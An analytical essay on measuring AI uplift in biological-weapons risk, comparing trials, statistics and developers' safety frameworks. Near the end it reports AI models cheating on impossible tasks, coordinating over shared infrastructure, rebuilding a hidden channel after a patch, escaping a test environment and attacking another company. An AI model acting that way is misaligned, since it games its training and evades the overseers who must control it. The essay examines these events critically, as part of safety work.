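Measured gains range from slightly below zero to a fourfold improvement in accuracy. Novices showed the fourfold improvement when solving biology problems at a computer. In the largest trial in a physical laboratory, novices with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks slightly less often than novices without them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different skills and measured gains in different units.

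### How a human-uplift study works

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who gets the model, and give everyone the same tasks. If volunteers chose their own group, those already good with AI might choose the model, and their skill would look like uplift. With random assignment, such differences between the groups arise only by chance, which the confidence interval accounts for.

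The comparison group usually has the internet without AI, and keeping AI out takes some effort. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the researchers blocked chatbots, the AI summaries on search pages, email and messaging. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said afterwards that they had occasionally used AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. As search engines build in more AI, an "internet only" baseline will become less like the internet people use.

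Hong and colleagues mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them, so that the scorers would not know which group a sample came from, although the volunteers knew their own group. The main analysis also included the 25 volunteers who left early or missed too many sessions. Excluding such people can undo the random assignment, because if frustrated volunteers leave one group more often, those who remain in it look more capable.

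Researchers must also choose which outcome to measure. They can have experts score a written plan, which is fairly cheap and safe, but someone may describe a procedure well and still be unable to carry it out. They can instead check whether a procedure worked in a laboratory. A pass-fail result hides partial progress, though, so two groups can have the same low completion rate even if one gets much further.

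Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the tasks alone. If it scores as well alone as with a volunteer, the volunteer may just be passing on its answers. If it scores better alone, the volunteers are not making full use of it, and a more skilled user might gain more.

### OpenAI's study of 100 people

Two early studies, both from January 2024, tested models far weaker than today's, so the studies are now useful mainly for learning how to interpret a small result.

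OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4.

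With the model, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. Because a scale from 1 to 10 spans nine points, the gains in accuracy are equivalent to about 9.8 and 2.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

None of these gains was statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, but OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. OpenAI didn't specify which group it meant, but it was probably the experts, whose gain was much larger.

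We can estimate a confidence interval from OpenAI's test result. The test was one-sided, which means it detects only improvements. With 25 people per group, a gain passes at the 5% level if it is at least 1.68 standard errors. The experts' gain of 0.88 passed, so its standard error was at most 0.88 / 1.68, or about 0.52, and its 95% interval was at most 0.88 plus or minus 1.05. On a scale of 0 to 100, that interval ran from about −2 to 22 at its widest. If the students' scores varied as much, the interval for their gain ran from about −9 to 15 at its widest.

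### Was the result reassuring?

OpenAI summarized the finding as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* has the result wrong in its title. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The experts with GPT-4 did better, but the study was too small to tell whether that was due to chance.

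Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" might overstate the results. OpenAI itself had warned against relying on significance tests here. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report p-values with and without the Bonferroni correction, along with the effect size and its interval.

The critics have the stronger case, because "at most" is a claim about the upper limit of the gain. For the experts, the interval may have reached 22 points, not far below the 25-point gain in accuracy that Raman and colleagues would call intolerable. The gain from GPT-4 was probably smaller than that, but the data are compatible with anything from no help to a great deal of help.

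On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it. Raman and colleagues treat raising a non-expert to expert level as severe, but they are referring to real weapons work, while this study tested written answers. OpenAI also cautioned that its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, which makes the gap to the experts easier to close. On nearly every task, more people reached 8 out of 10 with the model than without it. OpenAI had chosen that score as a sign of increased concern, but the increase was not statistically significant either.

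### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, report an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two had the internet and an AI model, with a different model for each team.

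Four biologists and four security experts rated the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the two groups' scores by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), so a plan that one group rated very low scored badly even if the other rated it highly. Plans by teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64).

The report gives each team's score, so readers can calculate an interval for the difference between the groups. Welch's method, which allows one group to vary more than the other, gives −1.25 to 0.80. On a scale of 0 to 100, the difference is about −3 points, with an interval from −16 to 10. This is fairly good evidence against a 25-point gain from those models. The exercise had little chance of detecting a smaller gain because it compared only four teams with eight. It could reliably detect only gains of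 about 18 points or more.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning a biological attack. These numbers do not support so strong a claim, and the researchers themselves list other explanations for the result. Their volunteers may not have resembled real attackers, for example, and one of the models refused many questions. Walsh objected that RAND had studied only planning but had also announced that such models did not increase the risk of an attack.

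Team composition seems to have mattered more than the models. An extra team of people skilled at getting around AI safeguards scored 5.24, the highest score, but its members had relied mostly on the scientific literature rather than the model. Only four experts scored this plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or AI scored 1.25 and 2.12 despite having models.

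### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the work, not only describe it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were safe and the virus harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

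The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) did so, a difference of −1.4 percentage points.

With so few successes, the usual formula for a confidence interval works badly. It assumes errors are symmetrical, and if only two of the 77 people had succeeded, the interval would have started below zero. Hong and colleagues instead used Newcombe's method, which starts from a Wilson interval for each group, the range of true success rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. The interval runs from 2.0% to 12.6% for the model group and from 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet group.

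The method then combines the distances from each observed rate to the ends of its interval. The upper limit for the difference uses the distance up from the model group's rate (12.6 − 5.2 = 7.4) and the distance down from the internet group's rate (6.6 − 2.8, or 3.7 before rounding):

−1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = 6.9

The interval's lower limit, calculated from the other two distances, is −9.9 points. Its upper limit is 6.9 points, so the interval excludes gains of 10 and 25 points.

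The result does not exclude a large relative gain. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rates were 4% without a model and 10% with one, the model would multiply the chance of success by 2.5 but add only 6 percentage points, and both figures lie within their intervals. A gain of 25 points would have meant about 24 successes in the model group, which had four.

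A study of a task this hard can easily exclude a 25-point gain, since even quadrupling a 6.6% success rate would add only 20 points. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting an increase to 12% and a 73% chance of detecting one to 17%, so they describe the trial as underpowered.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

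The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these gains was significant. The largest was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a gain of 13.6 percentage points (interval −1.8 to 28.1). Because the interval extends past 25 points, following the approach of Raman and colleagues would mean running a larger study of this stage.

Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gain in cell culture was 17.2 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four separate tasks. The result would not be significant under a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0125. But the model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

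Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because a volunteer who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead is counted again at later steps. Still, Hong and colleagues put the probability that the model helped people get further at between 81% and 96% for each task.

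After the trial, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold.) The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. This analysis makes better use of sparse data, but it deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

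Multiplying a success rate by 1.42 adds about 3 percentage points if the rate is 6.6%, and 23 points, close to the Berkeley limit, if it is 55%.

### Fourfold gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 makes the gain clearly detectable.

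The gain in percentage points depends on the baseline. If novices without a model answered 5% of the questions correctly, those with one would answer about 21% correctly, a gain of 16 points. With a baseline of 10%, the gain would be about 32 points. The gain exceeds 25 points if the baseline is above about 8%.

Zhang and colleagues also had scores on four of the problem sets from experts who used only the internet, which allows a more direct comparison with the Berkeley scale. Novices with models beat these experts on three of the four. By that measure, the models had brought non-experts past expert level, which Raman and colleagues call severe. But the test covers problem-solving at a computer, which is only part of what a weapon would require.

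The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices were failing to bring out, or perhaps to trust, the models' best answers. This result also suggests that much of the fourfold gain came from the models' own ability to answer the questions.

That helps to reconcile this result with the laboratory trial. A novice can copy an answer from a screen but can't acquire manual skill or the ability to recognize healthy cells that way. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. The models also made mistakes that were hard for novices to notice. In molecular cloning, for instance, people with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

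There is little other laboratory evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) gave novices a common but complex procedure to perform, with either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The pilot study was too small for statistically significant results, but they found direct observation useful for identifying points in people's use of AI where controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate work.

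### Anthropic's multiples

Anthropic also reports its uplift trials as ratios. Vaccaro and colleagues favour ratios because they make it possible to compare tests that use different units. They give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that might raise a safety concern.

A fivefold limit is much looser than it sounds on most written tests. If people without the model score 10%, the limit allows a gain of almost 40 points. If they score more than 20%, no model can reach the limit, because five times their score is over 100%. The limit is stricter than a 25-point limit only when the baseline is below 6.25%. A developer that sets its level of concern as a multiple should therefore measure the baseline on a particular test before choosing the multiple for that test.

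Ratios are also imprecise when groups are as small as the 8 to 10 people in one of Anthropic's trials. Suppose ten people without a model average 30% on a plan and ten with one average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. The ratio is 2, with an interval from about 1.2 to 3.3. The gain is 30 points, with an interval from 11 to 49. There would be little doubt that the model had helped, and the estimated 30-point gain would exceed the Berkeley limit. But a company that set its level of concern at a fivefold gain could describe the same result as well below that level.

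### Newer models and real attackers

The models in the laboratory trial were the best available in mid-2025, and GPT-5 was added only for the last two weeks. Developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, which was one of the obstacles for their volunteers.

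How people use AI also changes. In the trial, 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although heavier users did not do measurably better at cell culture.

New trials cannot keep up with new models, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks. The laboratory trial gives reason to be cautious about such predictions. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the central tasks, a gain of 15 percentage points, but the trial found no gain. A formula fitted to older trials could overestimate or underestimate uplift, particularly if a new model overcomes an obstacle that had stopped nearly everyone.

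Real attackers might do worse or better than the volunteers. A gain in laboratory skill could matter less to them because they would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid attention, which Hong and colleagues left out. But they could work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings, recruit a trained biologist and keep trying after repeated failures. A trial estimates the average gain across its volunteers, while an attack might depend on a few unusually capable people.

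Studies also have to use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that performance on a harmless task predicts performance on similar tasks before extending the results to the dangerous one. Their example of strong prediction is a harmless task whose scores account for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on the similar tasks. This is a modest requirement, since almost three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

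### The gains side by side

The table converts each gain to percentage points or, where experts gave ratings, to points on a scale of 0 to 100. "Open" means the interval includes gains both above and below the mark. The two OpenAI intervals are the estimates derived from its footnote. The last row assumes two different baselines.

Only the fourfold gain on tasks done at a computer is clearly detectable, and its size in points depends entirely on the baseline. The laboratory trial appears twice because its result for the main outcome rules out a 10-point gain, while its result for cell culture does not rule out even a 25-point gain.

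| Study and outcome | Gain in points (95% interval) | Detectable? | At least 10 points? | At least 25 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, experts' accuracy | 9.8 (−2 to 22 at widest) | Only without correction for multiple tests | Open | Excluded |
| OpenAI, students' accuracy | 2.8 (about −9 to 15) | No | Open | Excluded |
| Mouton and colleagues, feasibility of plans | −3 (−16 to 10) | No | Borderline | Excluded |
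| Hong and colleagues, three central tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | No | Excluded | Excluded |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | No | Open | Open |
| Zhang and colleagues, problems at a computer | 16 (8 to 29) from a baseline of 5%; 32 (16 to 59) from 10% | Yes | Open at 5%; yes at 10% | Open at both |

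## What should a small measured gain set off?

Raman and colleagues want developers to respond to a small gain by searching for other hazardous capabilities and starting work on mitigation. A model that answers slightly more biology questions correctly may also have become better at planning, using software or spotting mistakes in someone's work, and the test that revealed the gain may measure none of these. Mitigation should start early because safeguards take time to build, and a developer that waits for a substantial gain may have none ready when it comes.

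The rule doesn't specify when to stop searching or who decides, so a developer could run one more test and claim to have followed it.

### From a 6-point gain to a decision

Suppose a developer gives its old and new models the same 500 questions on hazardous biology. The old model gets 52% right and the new one 58%. Only one of the two models is right on 100 of the questions, so the margin of error on the 6-point gain is about 4 points, and the gain is detectable. But the benchmark cannot show whether the new model crosses the developer's intolerable-risk threshold, which is a 25-point gain in the accuracy of plans that volunteers write with the model's help.

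The table gives one way to proceed. All the figures are invented, and the developer would fix the criteria before seeing any results.

| Step | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test with 1,000 fresh questions | Stop if the 95% interval lies wholly below 4 points | Gain of 5 points, interval 2 to 8; continue |
| Improve elicitation for both models | Stop if the new model still scores below 60%, the average for biology graduates with the internet | Old model 57%, new model 71%; continue |
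| Test related skills and the use of tools | No stopping; the results decide what experts examine next | 30-point gain in finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| Expert red-teaming | Stop if experts find no task on which the model helps more than the internet | Experts find it useful for correcting protocols; continue |
| Uplift study, 60 people per group | Breach if the interval reaches 25 points | Gain of 14 points, interval 7 to 21; no breach |

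The developer should estimate the gain from the fresh questions alone. It noticed the original benchmark because the score was high, so that score is probably partly due to luck, and the model may have seen some of the questions in training. The developer can stop the search only if the interval excludes a 4-point gain. If a statistically insignificant gain were enough to stop, a developer could end the search by using too few questions. With 1,000 questions, a model that had not improved would meet the stricter criterion about four times in five.

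For the elicitation step, Raman and colleagues recommend giving testers a version of the model that they do not have to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training). Testers should also be able to add improvements an attacker could foreseeably make, such as software tools or extra training on specialist material. In the example, this raises the gain from 5 points to 14. The developer has to put the same effort into testing the old model. Otherwise, it will mistake the effect of better prompting for an improvement in the model itself.

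Stopping at this step is reasonable if the model does badly. According to a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, most cheap tests are easier than the task developers worry about, so a model that does worse on them than a person without AI is unlikely to be able to stand in for an expert adviser. A good score proves much less, because the model may still fail at the harder task.

By testing related skills, the developer can find out whether the small gain was a sign of a larger gain elsewhere. In this case it was, because the model has improved by 30 points at finding errors but by only 14 at answering questions. Raman and colleagues also want developers to test models in combination, because a model with detailed weapons knowledge becomes more dangerous if an attacker can pair it with another that is good at planning.

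Red-teaming, in which experts probe the model intensively, costs more than a benchmark, so Raman and colleagues would save it for models whose benchmark scores suggest a high potential for misuse. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests deciding what to probe by having a human expert play a future AI model and advise novices by text chat while they attempt a safe version of the work. The conversations show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and the developer can turn the novices' questions into cheap automated tests for later models.

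### What the gain means for an attacker

Before deciding how to respond, the developer should update its threat model, its account of who might cause harm and how. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. The attacker already has some, such as money, training or materials, and a model adds others. The resources the attacker still lacks matter as much as those the model adds.

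In the example, a trained biologist can already find errors in a protocol, so the gain matters mainly for novices, who would still need materials and practical skill. CSIS makes a similar point about a real result from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using the internet alone. That result is evidence about writing protocols, not about carrying them out.

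The developer in the example has not breached its threshold, but it has less room than before. Suppose the old model produced a gain of 5 points in the same kind of study. If the next model improves by as much as this one did, its gain will be 23 points, with an interval reaching 30, and it will fail. So the developer releases the current model with filters and monitoring, keeps the weights private and starts building stronger safeguards for the next model. It records the estimates, the criteria, who made the decision and when the next test is due. Raman and colleagues want regulators or internal review boards, red-teamers and auditors to receive such records, including the limitations of each test.

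The developer might mistakenly clear a dangerous model at any point where testing can stop. The example has four such points, including the final decision. If the developer wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time at each point, and the errors are independent, it catches the model only 66% of the time (0.9^4). With an error rate of 2%, it catches the model 92% of the time. The developer should therefore stop at an early test only on strong evidence that the model is harmless, even if many harmless models go on to the next step. If 30% of harmless models continued past each of the first three points, fewer than 3% would reach the uplift study.

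### What sets off further tests at the developers

Anthropic used a two-stage procedure until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, so a fourfold increase is equivalent to training the old model with four times the computation.

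Below that level, the policy required no further testing, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order it. A 6-point gain in biology would therefore not have triggered anything by itself. This is a weakness by the standard of the Berkeley rule, because a model can improve in one dangerous area without improving much overall.

The policy was stricter once a full assessment began. Anthropic had to map the most likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that realistic attackers could not elicit those skills, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If it couldn't make this case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. For a model just below the threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were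 in place.

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024, after finding that frequent deadlines led to rushed work. One round of tests had finished three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation, and some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step.

Version 3.0 removed this trigger, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no compute multiple. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

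The new policy covers more of the evidence than the old trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, and it makes Anthropic's reasoning public. But the old trigger was harder to dispute. Anthropic now decides what counts as "significantly" more capable, and the 30 days begin only when it makes that determination. The 30-day rule also leaves out weapons, so Anthropic need not publish an analysis of an internal model's gain in biology until it releases the model or writes its next Risk Report.

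The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, comes closer to the procedure in the example. OpenAI first runs "scalable evaluations", automated tests with preset indicator thresholds. It can follow these with "deep dives", which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The trigger is a score in the dangerous area itself, so a gain in biology can lead directly to more biology tests.

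Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets alert thresholds low enough to warn that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, Google said it had sped up its work on mitigations. This response fits the Berkeley rule because Google acted before any breach and did not treat the alert as one.

### Acting before the investigation ends

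A developer can apply safeguards before it finishes investigating. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that a developer can adopt quick, cheap measures to reduce a risk as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. Formal thresholds are for safeguards that are expensive or take a long time to prepare.

After the 6-point gain, the developer could tighten its filters on biology questions on the first day and wait for the uplift study before restricting who may use the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed other measures that would suit this period, such as switching to a less capable model for one subject or making automated monitoring more sensitive. The developer can easily reverse all of these if the investigation finds nothing. It should not publish the weights until the investigation is over, because it could not undo that.

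Developers have several times acted on evidence that fell short of proof. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had followed similar reasoning with Claude Opus 4 in May.

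Anthropic also took a smaller step as its models approached its threshold for AI research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, in which a model secretly works against its developer, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. This step was proportionate because it provided much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, without committing the company to the conclusion, which it doubted, that the model had crossed it.

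On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened its controls and, according to Reuters, paused any internal work on the model that did not meet them. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Had OpenAI waited for a firm conclusion before acting, its staff would have gone on using the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

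OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after the designation, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The Seoul commitments allow this kind of release, which makes precautionary classification easier for a company to accept because it can still sell a model it calls Critical.

These cases are evidence that developers can act under uncertainty, but they all concern models already close to a threshold. They don't show that a developer would do much about a 6-point gain. Companies also have reason to publicise their caution, so the public record probably underreports cases in which they noticed a warning and took no action.

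In one such case that came to light, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, some weeks earlier models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. After this caused an outage, OpenAI discovered it, patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the attack on Hugging Face.

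The earlier episode involved bad behaviour, not a measured gain in capability, and its importance is easier to see in hindsight. But OpenAI fixed the fault it had found without finding out what else the models could do, or would try to do, which is just the kind of mistake the Berkeley rule is meant to prevent.

### Would intermediate warning levels help?

Most precautionary steps depend on a developer's discretion. Anthropic added protections against novel weapons for Mythos 5 although the model fell short of CB-2 and no preset rule required it to. One remedy is to keep the existing thresholds and add lower warning levels, each with a response the developer has promised in advance.

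The case for these levels is that thresholds describing a finished result, such as making and using a weapon, are biased towards the conclusion that a model hasn't crossed them. A developer can reach that conclusion by finding one missing step, but to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, it needs evidence about the whole process, which it can't ethically test from end to end. Suppose the process has five steps, and the developer is 80% confident that the model could provide enough help with each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it could help enough with all five is 33% (0.8^5). The developer can honestly say that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, even though the evidence suggests that it could help enough with each step.

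A warning level would apply to a single obstacle and use something a study can measure, such as how long novices take or how often a human has to correct the model. In the 2025 laboratory trial, people with AI finished cell culture about six days sooner than people without it, even though no more of them completed the central tasks. This faster completion could have triggered a warning level based on time.

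Anthropic's 2025 policy already had one warning level of this kind, for autonomy. A model reached it when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly so. It also promised to publish an update and start testing for the full threshold on AI research. A developer could do the same for biology by setting a warning level at, say, a 10-point gain in one stage of the work.

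Warning levels have drawbacks. Each needs a numerical threshold, and nobody has a better way to derive a 10-point warning level than a 25-point limit. More levels also mean more tests and more false alarms. Removing one obstacle may matter little if an attacker still faces others, so a warning level should specify the attacker as well as the task.

These drawbacks are tolerable as long as reaching a warning level has modest consequences, such as a month of tests and tighter filters. A badly chosen level would then waste some effort. But a warning level that blocks a release is another intolerable-risk threshold, and developers will have the same reason to avoid detecting small gains. Warning levels with modest consequences are therefore worth adding, chiefly because they would commit a developer to a response before it knows which result would be convenient.

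### Can "investigate further" become an excuse?

A developer that doesn't want to act can always ask for more evidence. Each new test takes time, and meanwhile the model may be in use or in training. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allows this kind of delay. As the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes it, if a model reached an evaluation threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or "implement additional protocols", which could include more precise early-warning tests. Better tests may be the right response to a false alarm, but a company could also use them to replace a warning it didn't like.

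The obvious response is to set a deadline for a full assessment. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment and a decision "ideally" within about a month. That is long enough for benchmarks, better elicitation and some red-teaming, but the 2025 laboratory trial alone took eight weeks. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month interval also suggests that testing deadlines can make the tests worse.

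It would be better to put the deadline on the safeguards. After a month, say, the developer would apply stronger safeguards unless it had shown they were unnecessary, and the investigation could continue for as long as it took. A slow investigation would then burden the developer more than the public. This brings back some of the incentive to avoid finding gains, but temporary safeguards would be a much smaller burden than a blocked release, and a developer that had prepared them early would lose little.

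The search can end with the "limit evals" that Karnofsky proposes, which are the hardest tests anyone could feasibly run within a year or so. One such test is whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test remains to show this, so he thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it and act. This rule applies only at a very high level of capability, so a developer concerned about margins of safety would need to have acted well before.

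Criteria stated in advance make it harder to explain a result away. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The same standard could apply to each step of an investigation, with rules like "continue if the elicited score is 60% or more" instead of "continue if the results are concerning."

Someone outside the company still has to check that it kept to its criteria. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Anthropic's current policy requires full external review in only two cases. The first is when a Risk Report covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research and also leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight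 body, asks for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements.

However, the chief executive approves the report before the reviewers see it. They receive it within a week of its going to the board and the trust and have 30 days to comment, so they may expose a bad decision too late to prevent it. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing reviews earlier. For a small gain, a simpler arrangement would help more. The developer could give the reviewer its criteria and deadline before the first test, so the reviewer would know at once if either changed.

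## Can small gains still be intolerable, together or alone?

A developer that follows the Berkeley rule judges each gain separately, but harm depends on more than any single gain. Developers release one model after another, an attack has several stages, some attacks would kill far more people than others, and a popular model has millions of users. Each of these facts supports an objection to tolerating small gains.

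### Ten models that each add 4 points

Suppose novices score 40% on a test of hazardous biology with the internet alone, and the limit on a model's gain is 25 points. A developer's first model raises the score to 44%, and each of the next nine models adds another 4 points, so novices using the tenth score 80%. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, every gain is 4 points, well below the limit. But the seventh model exceeds the limit when compared with the internet alone, with a gain of 28 points.

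Comparing each model with its predecessor also makes the gains harder to detect. A pass-fail study needs about 2,400 people per group to reliably detect the step from 40% to 44%, but only about 46 to detect the seventh model's total gain of 28 points. A developer running ordinary-sized studies could truthfully report no significant difference ten times in a row.

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with those already available can help show what one release adds, but they call relying on such comparisons a "slippery slope", because more models come out each year and each one makes the next look acceptable. They warn that risk could grow exponentially, which would happen if every model could add a fixed percentage to the risk of the one before. At 10% per model, the risk would be 2.6 times as high after ten models and 6.7 times as high after twenty. If every model could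 instead add a fixed amount, risk would grow more steadily but would still eventually pass any limit.

The concern is greatest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Each open release therefore permanently raises the baseline against which a developer would judge the next one.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers disagree on the baseline for judging a model, which may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. The review warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone noticing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of company policies on cyberattacks, saying that most of them judge new models against existing AI.

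These warnings are less independent than they look, because both 2026 papers cite the same work by Alaga and Chen, and the cyber paper shares five authors with the paper that proposed the rule. However, the arithmetic of the ten models does not depend on the warnings being independent. The warnings describe what could happen and do not measure how far risk has already risen.

A moving baseline is safe if the permitted increase is zero. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, so risk cannot build up from one system to the next. Applied to AI, though, this principle would set a zero threshold, which hardly any capable new model could meet. A developer that wants to tolerate small gains therefore needs a fixed baseline.

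### The trouble with the web of 2023

Raman and colleagues note that Anthropic's October 2024 policy used such a baseline, the information available on the web around 2023. This baseline is hard to use in a study because researchers can't give volunteers the web of 2023. Search engines now include AI, many newer pages contain AI-written text, and the volunteers may have learned some of their biology from a chatbot. A developer could reuse an old comparison group's scores, but the new volunteers might differ from the old ones, and random assignment would no longer protect against this.

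A fixed baseline can also credit a new model with help that people could already get from another model. Suppose anyone can download a model that raises the novices' score from 40% to 70%. A small company then builds one that raises it to 66%. That is 26 points above the score with the 2023 web, so the new model breaches a 25-point limit, even though keeping it off the market would not reduce the help available to an attacker.

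Raman and colleagues reply that an unaddressed risk doesn't excuse adding another like it. That is fair if a company can put safeguards on its model and still sell it, but less convincing if the company has to abandon an open release that would make no difference to attackers. Still, if the limit rose whenever somebody published a dangerous model, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone else, which seems worse.

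In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out a further danger in using a baseline that includes the models a company expects its rivals to release. Each company may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

As models improve, nearly all of them will exceed any baseline from 2023. The threshold will then no longer distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and will act as a permanent requirement for safeguards. The same test score may also mean less danger than it did in 2023 if defences have improved, for example if companies that sell laboratory materials screen their customers better.

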